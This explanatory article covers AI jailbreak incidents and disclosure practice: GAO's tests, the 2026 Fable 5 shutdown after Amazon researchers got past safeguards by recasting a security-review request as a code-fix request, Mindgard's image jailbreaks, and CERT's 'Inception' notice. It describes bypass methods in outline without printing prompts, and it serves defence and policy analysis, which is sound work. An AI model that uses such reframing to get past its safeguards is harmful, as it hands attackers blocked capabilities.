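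Random assignment also helped, because investigators who chose which platform got which scenario could have given each one the subject on which it was weakest. But four tests still aren't enough to compare the platforms. According to ABC News, GAO tested each platform once, and no platform faced both scenarios. Even with the platforms' names attached, a difference between A and C could have come from the platform, the scenario or luck.

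The tests show success rates only roughly. One success in one run rules out very little, since a method that works 5% of the time will succeed on its first try one time in 20. Four successes in four runs are more informative, if we assume the investigators had the same chance $p$ on every platform. Their chance of succeeding all four times is then $p^4$, which is below 5% when $p$ is below about 47%. So investigators with GAO's skills probably had a good chance of succeeding in any given run. But each run could last most of a day and include many prompts, so the results don't show how often a single request works. A less experienced person might also need much longer.

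Although letters replace the platforms' names, readers still know that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a plan, because all four failed. They don't know which platform produced which plan, or which company's safeguards took the most effort to get past. That information would help customers choose a product and give the companies a stronger reason to improve.

GAO also redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse of its work, which makes it hard for anyone outside the agency and the companies to repeat the tests under the same conditions. The products have also changed. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5. The results are strong evidence that the four products failed in spring 2026, but weaker evidence about the versions people were using when the news came out.

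Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since a method that produces a workable bomb plan shouldn't be on a public website. But GAO could give the prompts in confidence to another tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and ask it to run them many times on the current versions. The second tester could publish only the number of attempts and failures for each named product.

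## What happened when a developer and a government disagreed about a jailbreak?

GAO published its findings months after its tests, but the Commerce Department acted much faster in June 2026. It restricted Claude Fable 5 about a day after US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken the model, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer.

In April, before the disagreement, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use to break into a system or damage it. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon was one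 of the first 12 partners and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone. The two share an underlying model, so only Fable 5's stronger safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking capabilities.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to provide cybersecurity information that its safeguards were supposed to block, and Amazon had told Anthropic. That day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every leading model were a concern,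 including those of Anthropic's rivals.

Amazon's reason for testing Fable 5 is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder's summary of Axios reporting. The published descriptions of the technique cover only Amazon's finding.

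One official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. In the same article, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

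The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company, and calls the step unprecedented. US rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

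### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday, June 16, with the controls still in place. By then, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way to judge how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

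Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic and the government could vet those partners, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safeguard classifier. In a letter to the company seen by Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

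### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic showed her the paper and asked her to appraise it, but didn't pay her for the appraisal (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moussouris created Microsoft's first program for rewarding people who report flaws, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

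Still, Anthropic chose the reviewer, and the choice annoyed officials. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration considered Moussouris a "radical Democrat". A reviewer chosen by both sides would have done more to settle the argument, though this complaint has no bearing on whether the appraisal was right.

Moussouris described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source software with publicly listed vulnerabilities and added new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the fixes.

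A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process. The publisher's chatbot revealed the murderer in its catalogue entry in a similar way. But programmers routinely ask for bug fixes, so here too honest and malicious users send the same words.

Moussouris therefore denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. In this view, the model was doing what defenders need it to do, and no one could stop it from doing so without making it worse at fixing software. Anthropic took a middle position, calling the technique a minor bypass. That seems more accurate, since Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much of the same information in answer to another.

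Their descriptions also differ on what the model produced. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The scripts and the code could be the same thing, because one way to test a patch is to attack the program before and after applying it. But working exploit code is usually more useful to an attacker than a patch, and Anthropic hadn't mentioned any such code in its first public response on June 12.

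The failure was real, whatever it should be called. Amazon reported it, Moussouris read the paper, and Anthropic confirmed that the technique had got past its safeguards.

### Could anyone else repeat it?

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic could reproduce the jailbreak. It reviewed a demonstration, went through the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, and then measured how often its new classifier blocked the technique, which required working examples. But neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has said how many attempts Amazon made or how often Fable 5 refused the reworded request.

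Outsiders had no fair chance to test the jailbreak because the public never had both its wording and the original system at the same time. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the shutdown. Moussouris described the technique publicly on Monday, June 15, when the model was already offline, and the model came back with a classifier designed to block that technique.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, its view is hard to reconcile with the order, although strong safeguards can still have a gap. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. Days after an executive order on AI testing in early June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations,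 according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't say how many prompts the figure is based on or how varied they were. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% get through. The figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would handle a different request for the same information. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the answer may contain information too vague to help an attacker.

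Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. This was partly right, because Anthropic's fix blocked the technique but also caused more false alarms in routine coding.

### Was it narrow or universal?

In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks by how far they get past its classifiers. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer one of these probably harmless requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

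The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Amazon's jailbreak wasn't universal. The researchers got help from the model with finding and fixing flaws, and they also got one exploit. No published account suggests that the same wording produced malicious software, ways to avoid detection or a complete attack on a network. However, a jailbreak that works for only one kind of task can still work on a lot of software. Anthropic's later draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by counting the targets a technique works on as well as the types of attack.

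The exploit makes the word "minor" harder to defend. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and shouldn't block. It classes fixing simple vulnerabilities as harmless and finding flaws that other tools can already find as low risk, though the classifiers block many requests of the second kind as part of a safety margin. Anthropic classes developing exploits as high risk and says it blocks their automatic generation. If the code in Amazon's report belongs in that group, the jailbreak went beyond the safety margin at least once. Anthropic replies that much weaker models can write the same exploit, which is a good argument that the code did little harm but doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

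Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found one. The UK institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, separate from Amazon's work, and that progress could have become more serious. Anthropic also disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

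### How much did it add?

Anthropic's case rested mainly on this question. On the evening of the order, it said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By June 30, it had more detailed results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

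Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back. But its claim is plausible, and others made similar ones. The open letter, organized by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, named several models that could review code in the same way. CyberScoop reported that some experts saw no evidence that anyone had reached the dangerous new abilities that worried officials. But Moussouris acknowledged that most of the signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper, so their letter is informed opinion about what such models can do, not a second check of Amazon's results.

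David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the jailbreak had breached the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos, Nolan reports. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same simple flaws matters little, because jailbreaking it wouldn't unlock Mythos-level skills.

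Anthropic compared what the researchers had obtained with what other models provide, while officials worried about what someone else might obtain with the same technique. Tests on easy code can't resolve that concern, because any good model will find all the flaws in such code.

Suppose a program has ten well-hidden flaws. Mythos 5 finds eight when asked directly, and Opus 4.8 finds one. If Fable 5 finds seven when asked to fix the code, the jailbreak has unlocked most of the ability the safeguards were meant to block. If it finds one, the jailbreak has added almost nothing. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and it may have run a test like this, but neither its announcement nor Moussouris's post describes one. The public evidence therefore shows whether the jailbreak unlocked such abilities for the flaws in Amazon's paper, but not for harder ones.

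### Did it justify the order?

Sacks wrote on X the day after the shutdown that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. Sacks also accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after years of warning about AI risk. Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico report that Nolan cites. Anthropic responded that it had never been told of specific flaws to fix and had never refused to fix anything, The Spectator Australia reports.

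In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models online until the letter came. It is less clear whether it refused to make a repair. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence and that it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. However, Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, Anthropic could not have made a repair instead of withdrawing the models, because the new classifier took about two weeks.

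In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. This confirms Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detail and leaves outsiders to reconstruct the government's reasons from posts and comments from unnamed officials.

A government can have good reason to act before it knows how serious a jailbreak is. Let $p$ be the chance that the jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, $D$ the damage they would do with it before a repair, and $C$ the cost of taking the model offline. Withdrawing it makes sense if

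$$pD > C$$

If the damage would be $10 billion and the shutdown costs $100 million, a chance of just over 1% that the damage will happen is enough to justify the shutdown. These numbers are invented, but they show why proof that the demonstrated flaws were minor might not have satisfied officials on June 12. The Center for AI Safety argued that because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, a government might be expected to step in if people could easily get past them.

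The same inequality also weakens the case for a long shutdown, because each test that finds nothing worse lowers $p$ while $C$ grows every day. Moussouris and the other signatories argued that $C$ was larger than officials realized because defenders lost a tool for finding flaws while attackers could use other models, including foreign ones beyond the reach of US law. A pause of a day or two to test the jailbreak on harder code would have been easier to justify on the public evidence than 18 days of controls.

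Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards have such gaps. That would follow if the rule covered all models, but the official who spoke to Axios described a narrower rule, for models at least as capable as Mythos. Competitors were approaching that level, however. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI announced on June 26 that it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, reportedly because of similar cyber concerns.

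The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute, though Sacks denied any connection.

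Solid evidence of Chinese access might have justified the order even if Amazon's jailbreak was trivial. Without that evidence, the case for the order depends on how much the jailbreak could unlock, which no one has shown publicly. Lutnick's announcement that he was withdrawing the controls doesn't settle this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the announcement refers to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means technology reaching people or places it shouldn't, which could cover a jailbreak, foreign access or both.

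The legal basis is also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

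## What happens after a failure is reported to the developer?

Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5 reached the Treasury secretary the week the model came out, but most people who find a jailbreak don't have that kind of access. They fill in a web form or write to a company's security address, and the company then follows a routine that AI companies adopted from software security.

In that routine, someone at the company reads the report, reproduces the flaw, decides how serious it is, fixes it and tests the fix. The finder then publishes the details. Suppose the detective publisher's website lets anyone read unpublished novels by changing a number in the page address. An engineer tries it, sees a novel, and finds the line of code that should have required a password. Once the engineer adds the check, the trick fails every time, so the finder can publish it without helping anyone read the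 novels.

When a chatbot gives an answer it should have withheld, there is no faulty line of code for the engineer to correct. The engineer can retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt or add a filter, but each of these works better on some wordings than on others. The engineer may not be able to reproduce the failure, and it may come back in a slightly different form after the fix.

### Getting someone to read the report

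In May 2026, Mindgard, a British startup whose business is attacking AI systems so that developers can fix them, told OpenAI that a simple prompt made ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images. Mindgard says it got only an automated reply, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC article republished by Graphic Online. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it.

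Someone at OpenAI may have read the report even though the reply was automated. Mindgard believes that OpenAI had already tried to block the prompt, and that the block was easy to get around. But because nobody at OpenAI answered, Mindgard had no obvious way to tell it that the block didn't work. In its statement to the BBC, OpenAI also referred to "this trend". Mindgard had adapted its prompt from one that many people were sharing as a joke, so OpenAI may have been reacting to the trend as much as to the report.

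Conventional security reports can be dismissed too. The security firm PromptArmor used Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports, to tell OpenAI that its API logs could leak data from customers' applications. After four follow-ups, the report was marked "Not applicable", and PromptArmor published its findings to inform OpenAI's customers. This is the firm's own account, and the flaw wasn't a jailbreak. If it is accurate, though, the unusual behavior of language models isn't the only reason reports are dismissed.

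A third party can at least make sure that a report reaches the developer. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned and then publishes a notice. In early 2025, it handled two jailbreaks. The researcher David Kuszmar reported one that used a fictional scenario, which he named Inception, and Jacob Liddle reported one that used a roundabout question. The center's notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight affected products for the first and seven for the second. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are on both lists.

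The center notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published its notice on April 25. The notice has entries for seven companies, but only DeepSeek's contains a statement. Yet it also says that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some may have replied informally, but the notice doesn't name them or describe what they changed, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic, for example, had fixed Claude.

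### Repeating the failure from the report

Mindgard later found that its ChatGPT prompt also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that when its journalists tried the prompt to confirm this, Grok repeatedly refused it. Mindgard responded that the prompt succeeds if one keeps trying.

Both accounts may be right, since a prompt that works only occasionally is often refused several times in a row. But "keep trying" is an unsatisfying reply, because no number of refusals can disprove it. If Mindgard had given a success rate, such as 12 in 100 attempts, Axios could have tested it.

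The CERT notice has a similar gap. It names the affected systems by brand, such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT", but not by model version, and it doesn't say how often either jailbreak worked. It gives each company a status such as "Not Affected" or "Unknown". These labels suit software, where a given version either has the flaw or doesn't, but they don't clearly describe a chatbot that fails 3% of the time. The companies may have received more detail in private.

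A form designed for AI failures would ask for the missing details. This is how someone might fill one in for the publisher's chatbot:

| Field | The reader's entry | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Exact model name, web app, free account | Test the same system |
| Time of the failure | June 3, 2:10 p.m. | Find the conversation in the logs and see which filters were running |
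| Conversation | All five messages and replies, plus any saved instructions | Rerun the last step with the original replies in place |
| Count | Four successes in 20 attempts | Work out how many attempts a fair check needs |
| Rule broken | The chatbot must not reveal endings | Judge the reply by the publisher's own rule |
| Already public? | One newspaper review names the murderer | Estimate how much harm the reply adds |
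| Who else is affected or knows? | Works on a rival's chatbot too; nobody else knows | Warn the rival and agree on a publication date |

The first four fields help the engineer reproduce the failure. The count is easy to leave out, though the reader can supply it with almost no effort. Without it, the engineer may stop after three attempts, not knowing that 14 would probably be enough.

The last three fields help with later decisions. A developer could ask for much more, but a long form discourages the amateurs who find many of these failures by accident. The developer can also fill in some fields from its own logs.

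### Deciding how serious it is

The CERT notice rates both jailbreaks as "low severity on their own" but adds that their systemic nature raises the risk, since almost the same wording worked on many products. It doesn't say how much this should offset the low rating.

DeepSeek received an example in which the model seemed to reveal its system prompt and internal settings. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked, and that the report described an ordinary jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The notice accordingly gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", although its main text lists DeepSeek among the affected products. DeepSeek may well have been right about the leak, but readers who see only that status won't learn that the company accepted that a jailbreak had taken place.

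The dispute over Fable 5 led to a proposal for a more systematic approach. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommends that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack along with variants of it, try it on other companies' models, and then judge it in four respects:

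- *Universality* is whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- *Depth* is whether it works in a single message, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.
- *Unlocks* are what the attacker gets, from material that is already available to abilities that could do severe harm and are otherwise out of reach.
- *Diffusion* is how many people could obtain or repeat it.

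Trying each attack on other models is probably the most useful part of this. Kuszmar's and Liddle's jailbreaks each worked on at least seven products, and Mindgard's prompt worked on two companies' models. A company that receives a report has no particular reason to test its competitors' models, and the person who found the attack may not have the time or accounts to do it.

The four headings are less help in deciding how to respond. Inception would score high on universality, since the notice mentions subjects from weapons to phishing emails, but perhaps low on what it unlocks. CNAS doesn't say how to weigh the two, so officials who agree on every score could still choose different responses.

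The scheme also assumes an attacker, and none of its four headings covers the chance that an ordinary user will run into a failure by accident. Mindgard's prompt contained no request for sexual or violent content, and its founder, Peter Garraghan, called it "perfectly innocent-looking". Someone playing with the popular version could conceivably have changed a few words and got the same images without wanting them. For a product as widely used as ChatGPT, the chance of such accidents may matter more than what a determined attacker can do.

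### Fixing the prompt or fixing the output

OpenAI told the BBC that it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard then made further small changes to the prompt and says it still got disturbing images. The firm sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in such results, but the BBC saw how the model was prompted and some of what it produced. The article doesn't give the number of attempts the altered prompt took.

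The wording of OpenAI's statement suggests why the fix was fragile. A safeguard that recognizes a type of prompt needs recognizable features to detect, and this prompt looked harmless. Malwarebytes, a security company that covered the case, notes that OpenAI's safety documentation describes text classifiers meant to block requests for harmful images. A classifier that reads only the request has little basis for blocking one that doesn't mention anything harmful.

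Checking the finished image avoids that problem, and OpenAI does this too. But an image filter needs a rule about which images to block. Under OpenAI's guidelines, ChatGPT should not produce erotica or extreme gore except where the context makes it appropriate, as in science, history, news or art. Images can therefore be ambiguous just as requests can, and a filter strict enough to block everything Mindgard found might also block medical illustrations or a poster for a war film.

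Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company found a way to get sexualized images of real and fictitious people from ChatGPT on January 1, told OpenAI on January 28 and published on February 19. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard later showed the BBC a new image that it said it had made with a different approach.

According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), researchers reported in October that they had gotten nude images from newer OpenAI and Google models, using a method that worked fairly consistently. This suggests that fixing individual reported failures hadn't removed the underlying weakness. It doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier fixes failed, since the method may have been new.

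Finding a jailbreak can also be much quicker than fixing one. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, whereas Anthropic's classifier for the Amazon technique took about two weeks. The two cases involve different companies and kinds of attack, but a developer that needs days for each fix will fall behind even a few skilled attackers if it blocks their prompts one at a time. Fixes that cover a whole class of attack take longer to build and are more likely to block honest users, as Anthropic's classifier did.

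### When "resolved" doesn't last

Kuszmar later described a series of jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major models. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, called on companies to slow deployment, be more open and fund large-scale safety research.

*Anthropic* (2026), an item on the Greek technology news site iGuRu.gr, relays a more specific complaint that Kuszmar had by December. Kuszmar and collaborators from the CERT team had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, Kuszmar tried Inception again and found that the same prompts worked. Kuszmar also says that Anthropic didn't answer further reports.

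So far this is one person's account, relayed second-hand, and Kuszmar is campaigning for slower deployment. Part of it fits the CERT notice, which lists Claude as affected by both jailbreaks. But the notice contains no statement from Anthropic, so it doesn't confirm that the company marked anything as resolved or show what it meant by "resolved".

If the account is right, Anthropic most likely fixed the models it was running at the time, and the fix didn't carry over to a later one. Kuszmar's new test came more than a year and a half after the CERT notice. Developers train new models and replace classifiers, and a defense that worked on the old combination may be missing from the new one.

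The original fix may also have been weaker than it looked. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time, and a fix cuts this to 5%. A developer that then tries the prompt ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. If that happens, its staff will close the report in good faith, but a finder who returns a month later and tries the prompt 20 times will probably see the failure again.

Kuszmar argues correctly that even a crude blocklist would have caught identical prompts, but developers don't rely on blocklists because they do almost nothing against reworded ones. A better approach is to treat reported jailbreaks as programmers treat bugs. Programmers routinely keep a test for every bug they have fixed and rerun all of them before each release, so that an old bug can't return unnoticed. Running a prompt 59 times gives a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs 5% of the time, so testing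 1,000 old prompts would take 59,000 requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests are already on a comparable scale or larger, so cost is a poor excuse. The tests wouldn't show whether new variants work, but they would catch the kind of failure that Kuszmar describes.

### Bounties and permission to test

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports that meet stated terms. Those terms determine what testers look for. Anthropic's bounty on its prototype classifiers, for example, offered money for a universal jailbreak, which directed testers towards what the company fears most. A bounty like that wouldn't pay for a prompt like Mindgard's, which produces disturbing pictures rather than answers to forbidden questions.

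Finders can also disagree with a company about whether they have met the terms, and usually the company decides, as with PromptArmor's "Not applicable". Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about private grading rubrics also applies, because a finder who can't see the rubric can't predict the payment or argue with the verdict. Press attention got OpenAI to respond to Mindgard, but a finder gives up the option of going to the press by accepting terms that require silence until the company agrees to publication.

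People who test a model without the developer's invitation risk losing their accounts. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, and read literally, that covers anyone who looks for a jailbreak in order to report it. The GAO investigators had accounts suspended during their tests. They could presumably get new ones, but a researcher who depends on a company's models for other work has more to lose and may decide not to report a failure.

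The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a company's public promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow its rules. The promise binds only that company. To check Inception on all eight products in the CERT notice, a tester would need a promise from each developer, and no developer could guarantee that a prosecutor would take the same view. A company also has to distinguish testers from attackers, who type the same prompts. Its rules can do this based on what people do afterwards, such as whether they report the failure promptly and keep the output private.

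### What the law requires companies to report

Developers have few legal duties to tell anyone about a jailbreak. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

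The law's definition is narrow. It covers tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights, and loss of control over a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

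An ordinary jailbreak is none of these. Mindgard's images and Inception wouldn't count, and even GAO's attack plans probably wouldn't, since nobody carried them out. A jailbreak would matter under the law mainly if someone used it to help cause a disaster, and by then a report would do little to prevent it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but also only for critical safety incidents, so it doesn't help with failures outside that definition. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, because developers see so many attempted jailbreaks that having to report each success would overwhelm the state with reports. Requiring developers to publish yearly totals of reports received, reproduced and fixed would be less of a burden, and would show whether Mindgard's experience was typical.

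### Publishing the details or keeping them back

In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent OpenAI and Anthropic preliminary results on jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Both companies acknowledged the results. The researchers then published their methods and success rates but withheld the exact prompts for the strongest attacks, to make misuse harder while the problems remained. They also argued that open discussion of weaknesses was necessary for fixing them.

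Publication lets other people check a claim, but checking a jailbreak depends heavily on the details. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt attacks without the original code, the attacks worked much less often, so a finder who publishes only a general description should expect some honest testers to fail to reproduce the attack. Publication also reaches developers the finder never thought to contact and gives a company that has ignored a report a reason to act.

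The main argument for withholding a jailbreak prompt is that using it takes little skill. An attacker who reads about a software flaw often has to write a program to exploit it, but anyone can paste a prompt into a chat window. Developers also can't repair some affected models, because people have already downloaded the weights.

With most software flaws, the finder and the developer can compromise on when to publish the details. The finder waits for the fix, and once users have installed it, the details are nearly harmless. This works less well for jailbreaks because fixes are often partial. Mindgard says a small change to the prompt gets past OpenAI's new safeguards. If so, the original prompt is still a good starting point for an attacker after OpenAI has announced a fix.

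Secrecy has limits too, because other people may find the same jailbreak. Mindgard's prompt was a slight alteration of one that was already circulating widely, so others could have found it by experimenting. If there is a 70% chance that somebody else will find and spread a jailbreak within a month, keeping it secret prevents that month's misuse in only 30% of cases, and the developer's other customers go without a warning either way. Secrecy makes much more sense for a technique that took an expert hundreds of hours to develop.

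Journalists covering the Mindgard case tried to report it without disclosing everything. The BBC saw the prompting and the images but did not publish the prompt. Axios reviewed the prompt for its Grok story. Malwarebytes chose not to link to Mindgard's June 22 post, partly because of the images and partly because OpenAI had apparently not yet replied to the May report. Malwarebytes describes OpenAI's answer to the BBC as coming later, but Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries the same BBC text, including OpenAI's statement, is dated June 18. If that date is right, OpenAI had already announced new safeguards when Mindgard published, which makes Mindgard's timing easier to defend.

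Under the CNAS proposal, the government would authorize disclosure in a way that minimizes security risk. An official body could see reports from several companies at once and withhold a jailbreak from publication until all of them had dealt with it. It could also withhold too much, and officials had reportedly just told CAISI to stop publishing its own evaluations.

Someone who finds a failure can set a fixed deadline for publishing it without anyone's permission. The CERT center published 50 days after it first notified most of the companies, whether or not they had replied, and Mindgard published its January finding 22 days after telling OpenAI. For a jailbreak, the finder could publish the product's name and version and the number of attempts and successes on the deadline, but give the exact wording only to the developer and to testers who agree to keep it private. A company that had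 ignored the report would then have to answer publicly for the failure rate, while attackers would learn little beyond the existence of a weakness.
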